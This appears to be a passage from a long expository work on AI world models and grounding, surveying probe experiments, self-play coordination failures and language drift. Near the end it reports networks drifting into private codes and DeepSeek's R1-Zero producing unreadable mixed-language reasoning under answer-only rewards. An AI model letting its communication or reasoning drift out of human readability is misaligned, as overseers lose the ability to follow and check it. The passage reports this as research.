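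Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects whether patients recover. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and only kinds 1 and 4 naturally have a certain blood pressure. The AI learns the effects of both treatments exactly, so it is grounded. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone the blood pressure of kinds 1 and 4.

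Bellot and colleagues construct two models that match the training environment perfectly, one describing reality and the other a false twin. Their equations give these recovery rates:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the second drug, in both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, in reality | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, in the false twin | 80% | 40% |

The twin is possible because the training data included no patients of kinds 2, 3 or 5 with that blood pressure. Both models are right about kinds 1 and 4, and their assumptions about the other kinds made no difference until the drug was introduced. If the AI has learned the twin, it will choose treatment A and predict that 80% of patients will recover, but only 20% will.

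Even people who have watched the AI can't predict which treatment it will choose, because its past behaviour fits both models. Bellot and colleagues calculate that, with the second drug, the AI might believe B is anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better. If the AI is told only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

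The example supports the view that the world must keep correcting an AGI, because correction in one environment wasn't enough. Experience of more environments would have helped. Bellot and colleagues prove that grounding in several environments narrows the range of possible beliefs, and a trial of both treatments with the second drug would have exposed the twin at once. Further improvement in training wouldn't have helped, since both models already fitted the training data perfectly. Asking people to check the AI's judgements wouldn't have helped either, unless one of them knew how the second drug changes the treatments' effects.

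For real systems, exact grounding is the assumption most likely to fail. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's beliefs to differ from the real probabilities by up to 0.1, the range widened to between 55 points worse and 88 points better for B. They also assume at first that observers know the AI's goal. If that goal is only loosely related to recovery, the range widens further, and if nobody knows how the two are related, observers can't usefully narrow down what the AI will do with the new patients from its behaviour in training.

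## Experiments on what trained networks represent

An AI's internal workings might show what it will do with new patients, even if its past behaviour can't. Anyone who has a copy of a trained network can record every value it computes. Finding out what those values stand for is harder, and researchers mostly use probes to do it.

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a much simpler program that people train to read one fact off those activations. We could record the activations of one layer in the kitchen robot's network 1,000 times while the robot holds a roll, and note each time whether the roll is stale. We would train the probe on 800 of these records and count its mistakes on the other 200. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a fixed weight, add up the results, and output "stale"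 if the total is high enough. Such a simple program can't compute much itself, so if it succeeds, the network had probably already computed whether the roll was stale.

A probe can still mislead us. It might succeed on almost any network, so researchers also try it on an untrained one. The trained network might also contain the fact without using it. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

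### A board inside a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, ran both checks on a small network they called Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The researchers trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as C5 and D6. They gave it no information that there was a board, or that C4 is next to B4.

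After training, the network's top guess for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games doesn't fully explain this, since the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5 from the training data.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. A more flexible, nonlinear probe got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the activations so that the probe would read one disc as the other colour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

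The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes work well when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a network that predicts legal moves only needs to represent which discs belong to the player who moves next. Converting "mine" to "black" also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine two facts in that way.

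So the network had divided up the board differently from us, and people who looked for our categories underestimated it. Its categories can be translated exactly into ours, because "mine" means "black" whenever it is black's turn. The kitchen robot's springy group has no exact translation into "food".

Later experiments mostly strengthened the result. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a probe that read the board with 99.4% accuracy. After the experimenters deleted the parts of the activations it relied on, a newly trained probe was 33% accurate, the rate expected from guessing among three answers. The network therefore seems to have no second copy of the board that a linear probe could read. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the board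 layout, with very similar features.

### A map inside a language model

Othello, with 64 squares and a few rules, is much simpler than the world that language models read about. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of that world. (This is the same Max Tegmark who distinguished external, internal and consensus reality.) They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, and trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude. They also trained probes to read dates.

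The score below is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average:

| What the probe read | Smallest Llama 2 | Largest Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Years in which historical figures died | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
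| Dates of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a probe could score well even if the network had no map. If the network recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could learn where the countries are and put every French town in the middle of France. They therefore trained probes with one country left out, then tested them on that country. The largest model's average error rose from 7% to 16%, on a scale where random guessing gives 50%. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the network has coordinates of its own, which the probe learns to convert into ours.

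Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested a simpler explanation using word vectors, an older technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers summarising which other words tend to appear near it. No network processes the place name. Probes on these vectors still predicted the coordinates of the same places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Llama 2 did considerably better, but mostly because it was better at getting the country or century right. Everything Barenholtz tested ordered items poorly within a country or century. Vectors for Wikipedia articles, which are separate for places that share a name, predicted years of death as well as the smallest Llama 2 did.

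This is probably because people mention nearby places together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that how often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places, and that this relationship alone is enough to produce a map inside a word-vector model.

The map can still be accurate. Lyon is closer to Geneva than to Lima, and text reflects that because the people who wrote it live in the world. But the model learns the map from what people chose to write about. The probes did worst on New York City, where many of the places were schools and housing blocks that few people outside the neighbourhood mention. Barenholtz's comparison also shows only what information a probe can extract, not whether the model uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark tested that briefly by altering individual neurons.

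### Taxi rides through Manhattan

A network can make legal moves without much of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no memory of the game, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

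For a more realistic test, they trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, north-west, east". One network learned from the shortest route for each ride, another from routes that allowed for varying traffic, and a third from random wandering.

All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Their top guess for the next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. When the first network planned new rides, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

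Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the networks treated two routes to the same corner as equivalent. If two taxis are at the same corner and have the same destination, the same onward routes are open to both, however they got there. A true map scores 1 on this test. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Their program kept to Manhattan's real streets wherever it could and added a false street only when a route required one. Even so, the map from the random-wandering network had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Occasional errors couldn't explain this, because when they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

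Finally, they forced the taxis to make random detours. These are the shares of rides that remained valid to the end:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wandering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the random-wandering network and came to a different conclusion: it had an accurate map. At 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the network's activations at least 90% of the time. They could also "teleport" the taxi by changing its position in the network's internal map. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that led to the destination from the new intersection, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections.

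According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network makes mistakes because it loses track of the current corner. It represents thousands of corners in overlapping ways, and its signal for the current corner weakens on long rides that are still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. The signal for a different corner can then become stronger than the correct one, and the network outputs a turn that would be legal at that other corner. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On rides with forced detours, the share that reached their destination rose from 63% to 72%. More than a quarter of those rides still failed, so losing track of the corner is probably not the network's only problem.

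They also noticed that the network represents two corners similarly if a taxi can make the same turns at both, much as the robot sorts things by what happens when it squeezes them. This limits the damage when the network confuses two corners, because a turn that is legal at one is often legal at the other.

Beckmann and colleagues' defence doesn't cover the networks trained on efficient routes. In the network trained on shortest routes, only 13% of intersections passed the same reading test. It had learned which routes a sensible driver takes but not much about the streets. This may be partly because it was trained on 2.9 million rides, compared with 91 million for the random-wandering network. But the network that allowed for traffic was trained on 31 million, and only 17% of its intersections passed.

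Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The network trained on random games usually treated two move sequences that led to the same board as equivalent, while a network that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games usually didn't. The amounts of training data again differed, with about 112,000 championship games against 20 million random ones. These results favour the view that a system needs correction from the world over the view that it needs agreement with people. Copying skilled people's choices seems to be a poor way to learn what other choices would lead to.

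### Kepler or Newton

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses and could predict a planet's position very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun, and could apply the same law to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law.

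They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' next positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to state the force on each planet, using a small number of correct answers. They reasoned that a network that already represented Newton's law would need only a few examples to get the rest right.

The network didn't get the forces right. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best-fitting formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which makes no physical sense. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all equally strange. On the same test, a simple program that received the true masses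 and positions recovered Newton's law.

They tested Othello networks in a similar way. When they trained one further to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that still allowed exactly the right next moves. This is surprising given the success of the Othello probes. Apparently, a network can contain an accurate representation of the board and still not use it when learning a new task.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it couldn't work out distances or forces.

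Liu and colleagues gave their networks plain coordinates and added a little noise to make them more robust. What the networks then learned depended on how much of the past they could see:

- A network that saw 100 positions represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998. It represented the force less well, at about 0.9.
- A network that saw only two positions did the reverse. It represented the force at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9.

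Their task was easier, because every planet orbited an identical sun and the networks never had to work out its mass. Liu and colleagues also had to know Newton's law before they could look for it.

The network with the longer view predicted orbits more accurately, even though it is the one that resembles Kepler. This is awkward for the view that a system can be judged by its own improvement. For a single planet and a fixed sun, ellipses and forces give the same orbits. They differ when something else happens, such as another star passing close by. A system that measured its progress by how well it predicted undisturbed orbits would have no reason to replace ellipses with forces. (The theorem that general agents contain world models doesn't apply to these networks, which only make predictions and have no goals to pursue.)

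### Do networks come to represent things alike?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis treats pictures, texts and sounds as partial views of one underlying reality. It predicts that as networks get larger and better, their representations will converge on the statistical structure of that reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. The hypothesis goes further than the theorems about Bayesian learners, which guarantee only that learners will make the same forecasts. If it is right, an AGI might develop concepts close to ours on its own.

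Each network arranges its activations in its own way, so we compare two networks by which things each represents as similar, rather than number by number. Suppose we show one network photographs of everything in the kitchen and give another network written descriptions of the same things. In the photograph network, the kitchen roll's two nearest neighbours are the sponge and the cloth. In the text network, they are the sponge and the butter. One of the two neighbours is the same, so the kitchen roll scores 0.5, and the average score over all the things is the networks' similarity. Huh and colleagues found that better language models were more similar to vision models by this measure. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that should count as strong agreement.

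Other measures compare the whole arrangement of things. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks tend to get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled one network's items, so that one network's roll might be compared with the other's bottle, and calculated the score that chance alone would produce. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. Networks trained on different kinds of data still matched in which things are neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours are.

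That leaves a much weaker hypothesis, which Gröger and colleagues call Aristotelian. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between a model's ability and its similarity to other models also appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that still showed a trend after the correction differ from the others in what they compare as well as in scale, so we can't simply conclude that networks' representations match in local detail but differ in overall structure.

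Even perfect similarity between the networks wouldn't show what they had converged on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a philosophical version of this objection, arguing that when several things occur together, we can't tell from correlations which of them a representation is about. The same problem arises in deciding whether the frog represents flies or small dark moving things.

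Networks may resemble one another because they learn from the same people, and this is the alternative explanation that matters for the dispute about AGI. Photographs and text are less independent than they seem, because people choose what to photograph and then write captions about whatever made them take the picture. A vision model may put rolls near butter because people photograph breakfast, and a language model may do so because they write about it. In that case, we couldn't infer from either model whether a learner with no human data would put them together.

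The Othello networks come closer to a fair test. Random games contain no human strategy or description, so the rules alone explain why networks trained on them represent the board. For everyday objects, we would want to compare a language model with something like the kitchen robot, whose only data come from its own squeezes. If both gave the roll the same neighbours, shared human data would be a much less plausible explanation.

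### Learning from video

Video contains much that people never write down, such as how a cup tips before it falls. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has long argued that machines should learn how the world works mainly from this kind of data. He doesn't think language models, which learn mostly from text, will lead to human-level intelligence.

LeCun also thinks that predicting every pixel would be a mistake. Suppose a kettle is boiling on the robot's table. Nobody can predict the exact shape of the steam, and a system that tried would waste most of its effort. His proposal, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns the visible and hidden parts of a scene into abstract representations and predicts one from the other. The system can then leave out the steam and keep the fact that the kettle is hot. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as learning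 which parts of the future are predictable and relevant.

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) is the largest test of the idea among these experiments. The system learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the representations of parts that the researchers had hidden. They then trained it on 62 hours of video from robot arms so that it could also predict the effects of an arm's movements. To have it move an object, the researchers give it pictures of the intermediate stages and the goal. The system predicts the results of possible movements and chooses those whose predicted result is closest to the next picture.

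The researchers ran the system on real robot arms in places it had never seen, without training it for the task. Meta reported that it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the object. That is good evidence that a system can learn a usable world model without words. *World Models* also reports 77.3% accuracy at recognising movements in short videos, but people chose the names of those movements, so the arm's success at putting a cup in the right place is closer to a test against the world.

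V-JEPA 2 supports LeCun's positive claim better than his negative one. It shows that video is enough for some simple handling of objects, but this doesn't rule out language models getting further by another route. The system also still depends on people, who filmed the million hours of video, mostly of things that interested them, and who supply pictures of what the robot should achieve.

### Teaching a machine's concepts to grandmasters

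People may be able to learn concepts that an AI system forms on its own. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, mastered chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for ideas that human players don't have.

They searched its activations for patterns that explained why it preferred one line of play to another. They kept a pattern only if it seemed to be missing from human games and if another network could learn it from examples. They represented each concept they kept by a set of chess positions in which it mattered for finding the best move, and didn't try to put it into words.

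Four top grandmasters then tried to solve some of these positions, studied the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved. With so few players, it is hard to say how much anyone else would gain, and practice alone could explain part of the improvement. But Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but can learn.

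The method is like teaching someone the robot's springy group by letting her squeeze the roll and the sponge. It needs a shared world but not a shared name for the concept. AlphaZero and the grandmasters play on the same board by the same rules, so a player who doubts one of AlphaZero's moves can play on and see what happens. We can't tell from the study how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn this way, because Schut and colleagues had already discarded those that another network couldn't learn.

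## Experiments on systems trained without people

Because AlphaZero had never studied a human game, it could form chess concepts that grandmasters lacked. Researchers have also trained other systems without human examples and tested how well they play, cooperate and communicate. Programs for chess and Go got stronger without those examples, but programs that have to work with a partner usually got worse at doing so.

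### Games that correct their players

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started from human play. DeepMind trained the early versions to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then had them improve by playing against copies of themselves, a method called self-play (Quanta Magazine, 2017). The next version, AlphaGo Zero, skipped the imitation and started with only the rules. After three days it beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

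Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. (This is the David Silver who later co-wrote "Welcome to the Era of Experience".) They called the program AlphaZero. In chess and shogi it played champion programs whose methods people had refined by hand for years. These are the results of 100 games against each opponent:

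| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero won | Drew | AlphaZero lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been much better at picking the moves worth examining. It also rediscovered the twelve most popular human openings. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

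Its training repeats four steps:

1. The network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move, *p*, and a forecast of the result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
2. A search tries out promising continuations and uses them to work out better move probabilities, π.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result, *z*, as −1, 0 or +1.
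4. Training adjusts the network to bring *v* closer to *z*, and *p* closer to π.

Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, the quantity that training reduces is:

(*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p*

Suppose the network forecasts 0.8 for a position and then loses the game. The first term is (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24. This is a large error, and finding it didn't require anyone to judge the position. The forecast is being calibrated against the world, which here is a chessboard. The rules of chess began as a convention people invented, but once they are fixed, whether a king is in checkmate doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

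It also helps that chess is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, sound self-play methods approach a strategy that won't lose on average to any opponent if the game is balanced. An opponent who plays quite differently from the program's copies can surprise it, but can't gain from that on average unless the program has fallen short of that strategy.

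In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program by self-play on a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy. It scored 78% on average against top human players, even though they could practise against it first. The researchers then trained another program only to exploit the first one's weaknesses, and it won about 90% of their games. Neither self-play nor the top human players had exposed those weaknesses. This is a problem for the view that a system can be judged by its own improvement, because testing a program only against its copies won't reveal a mistake that none of them can exploit.

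### Two codes that both work

Training with a partner causes a different problem. Suppose two kitchen robots sort rolls together, and half the rolls are stale. One squeezes each roll to tell whether it is fresh, but it can only flash a green or red light. The other sees only the light and puts the roll in the bread bin or the compost. They score a point each time a roll ends up in the right place.

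One possible code is "green for fresh, red for stale". Let *p* be the chance that the signalling robot uses this code for a given roll and not the opposite one, and let *q* be the chance that the sorting robot reads the light by this code. The roll ends up in the right place if both use the same code, so:

chance of success = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

At first neither robot has a preference, so *p* and *q* are both 0.5 and the robots succeed half the time. If *p* and *q* happen to drift up to 0.6, success rises to 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%. Training rewards this and pushes them further up, until both reach 1. If they drift down to 0.4 instead, success also rises to 52%, and training pushes them down to 0. Either way, the robots end up succeeding every time.

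Imagine that pair A has learned green for fresh, and pair B has learned red for fresh. Then someone swaps their partners:

| Robot that signals | Robot that sorts | Rolls in the right place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From pair A | From pair A | 100% |
| From pair B | From pair B | 100% |
| From pair A | From pair B | 0% |
| From pair B | From pair A | 0% |

The mixed pairs do worse than if they had ignored the lights and guessed. More training beforehand wouldn't have helped, because each original pair already had a perfect score. All four robots are right about the world, since both signallers can tell a stale roll from a fresh one every time. The original pairs differ only in their convention for the lights. On the community argument about meaning, each of these pairs might count as a tiny community in which "green" has a correct use. A person who joined them would probably expect green to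 mean fresh, so she would do well with pair A and terribly with pair B.

### Hints that only copies understand

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested for this problem in the card game Hanabi. The players work together to build five stacks, one per colour, each in order from 1 to 5. A perfect score is 25. You can see your partner's cards but not your own. You can use a hint to point out all your partner's cards of one colour or one number, and the team loses if it plays three cards out of order.

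Self-play programs soon learn to use hints as a private code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which "blue" can tell a partner to play the leftmost card. Hu and colleagues used a leading self-play method to train twelve agents with different network designs and random starting points. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves but only 2.52 with each other. In one bad pairing, one agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second".

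Hu and colleagues propose a remedy called Other-Play, which randomly renames the colours for each player during training. If an agent hints "blue" to mean "play the leftmost card", its partner may see the hint as "red", so the code doesn't help. The agent has to look for a strategy that still works after the renaming.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, but a separately trained partner will probably have settled on another. An agent trained with Other-Play chooses the tenth, because it is the only lever that a stranger could also single out. Other-Play can't help the robots with the lights, however, because neither colour stands out and random renaming would leave them at 50%.

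In Hanabi, Other-Play helped a great deal. The table also includes agents with an added training task, predicting which of their own cards they could play:

| Training | With copies | With separately trained agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and the added task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play, the added task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

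Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting points, so a high score with other machines didn't guarantee a high score with people. The Other-Play agent did only about as well as an earlier program whose designers had written its strategy by hand to suit people. It also needed people to specify which features of the game, such as colours, were interchangeable.

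Later work used Other-Play for comparison. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), agents trained with Other-Play tend to hint a card's number to mean "play this card". This is still a convention, but a new partner could probably guess it.

### Cooking with a stranger

Hanabi hints are a kind of language, so their dependence on convention isn't surprising. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found a similar problem in a task without any signals. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Most of the five kitchens were designed so that the cooks would get in each other's way or need a joint plan.

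The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others with a small population of AI partners. For a third type, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, trained a network to imitate the players, and used that network as the agent's training partner. They set aside some of the recordings to build a second such network, which stood in for people in the first tests.

The self-play agents did extremely well with copies of themselves. They did much worse with the stand-in and struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. The agents trained with imitated people scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in two. Overall, their advantage over the self-play agents was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01). But the researchers had excluded 41 games in which they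 judged that people weren't trying to cooperate. When those games were included, the result fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06).

The agents' mistakes were mostly in coordinating with their partners, not in cooking. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. It would wait for its partner to deliver the soup from there while the person was filling the bottom pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until they gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which is probably why the gap was smaller with them than with the stand-in.

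Carroll and colleagues use a small example to explain the contrast with chess. In a competitive game, an agent that expects to score 3 against perfect play may get 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, it may choose a plan that scores 8 if its partner makes the best choice, but get only 1 when she doesn't.

It wasn't clear from this study whether agents need human data or just more varied partners. Later results suggest that variety helps a lot. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to cope with many different conventions and tested it with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. The participants scored higher with the agent, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

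However, training with varied partners doesn't teach an agent what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of the game with tomatoes as well as onions. A person who dislikes onions might reasonably make only tomato soup. An agent trained with a varied pool of partners ignored this and added onions, which made the soup worthless. All its training partners had been trying to maximise the score, so it had never played with one that had personal preferences. Researchers also still use human testers. In *CooT* (2025), which tests an agent that tries to adapt to a new partner during play, people cooked with seven different agents in each of three kitchens.

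### Alliances without words

Full Diplomacy has seven players, who compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. One player's army can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly, so players who never agree on a plan make little progress. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their plans through their moves.

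Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called DORA on this version entirely by self-play, then put one copy of a program into games with six copies of another. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3%.

| Single player | Six other players | Single player's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
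| DORA from the second run | DORA from the first run | 3.2% |

DORA did poorly among programs that played like people, but those programs did even worse among copies of DORA. In the last two rows, the two versions of DORA differed only in their random starting points, yet each was a bad partner for the other, like the robots from pairs A and B. So bad play by the human-like programs can't fully explain DORA's trouble with them.

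A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play but charged the program for playing unlike people. They first trained a network to imitate human games. If τ stands for its move probabilities and π for the new program's, the new program tries to maximise:

expected score − λ · *D*KL(π ‖ τ)

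The second part measures how far the program's choices are from the imitated human ones, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. This is ordinary self-play when λ is zero, while a very large λ makes the program just copy people. Bakhtin and colleagues varied λ during training so that the program would learn to play with both careful and careless partners.

Two versions of the program, called Diplodocus, played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. The two versions had average scores of 27% and 26%, while DORA averaged 13%. This shows a large gain over self-play from scratch. The margins of error were about 4 points, so the result doesn't prove that Diplodocus was better than the best human players, one of whom averaged 25% over 13 games.

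Bakhtin and colleagues also tried using human games only as a starting point. A program that began by imitating people and then trained by unrestricted self-play scored 15% against a mixture of programs, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for Diplodocus. Its moves became less like people's as training went on. This bears on whether an AGI would need people only at the start. The program needed a constraint throughout training to keep its human conventions, but a fixed collection of old games was enough to provide one without human supervision.

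Meta extended this work in 2022 with Cicero, which played the full game and negotiated with people in English. It learned its English from messages that human players had sent. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that a program that learned to communicate by self-play alone would "almost certainly not converge to using English".

### English that stops being English

Even a system that starts out with good English can lose it. Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela showed this in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) with a translation game. One network translated a French sentence into English, and another translated that English into German. Both had already learned from human translations. The researchers then trained them together, rewarding them only for the quality of the German.

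The German improved, but the intermediate English got worse. It had become a private code between two networks, and the reward did not require anyone else to understand it.

Lee and colleagues tried two remedies. One rewarded English to which a language model assigned a high probability, and the other rewarded English that identified the right photograph in a set. Combining them worked best. The photographs can reveal errors that a language model would miss. For example, if the networks swapped the words "cat" and "dog", they might describe a photograph of a dog as "A cat runs along the beach". A language model would still rate that sentence as likely, but it wouldn't match the photograph. Although the photographs connect the words to the world, the method still depends on people, because the network that matches sentences to photographs learned from human captions.

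*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) points out that several remedies for drift in effect penalise a system for moving away from a language model trained on human text. The same kind of penalty kept Diplodocus close to human play, and it has since become common in training language models with human feedback.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that it had trained to reason mainly by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming. The model got much better at both, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly reduced performance. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore does nothing to encourage readable reasoning, and can discourage it when readability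 lowers performance.

### Names that language models settle on

Separate systems can also agree on new conventions without any person choosing them. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024, journal version 2025). They put copies of a language model into groups of 24 to 200. In each round, two members each chose a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from the same list. They gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't, then saw each other's choice. Each member had a record of only its own last few rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

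After enough rounds, nearly everyone in a group used the same name, although nobody had told the models to agree on one and no member could see how the whole group was doing. Some names became the shared name much more often than others, even when a single model without any history showed no preference between them. Apparently, small differences in how the models reacted to a success or a failure added up over many meetings. The researchers could also overturn an established name by adding enough members that kept using a different one.

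The light game can explain much of this. A name that has worked a few times is more likely to work again, so a name that succeeds early by chance can spread. But all the members of a group could meet each other, whereas pairs A and B trained separately. Two such groups, kept apart, might well settle on different names.

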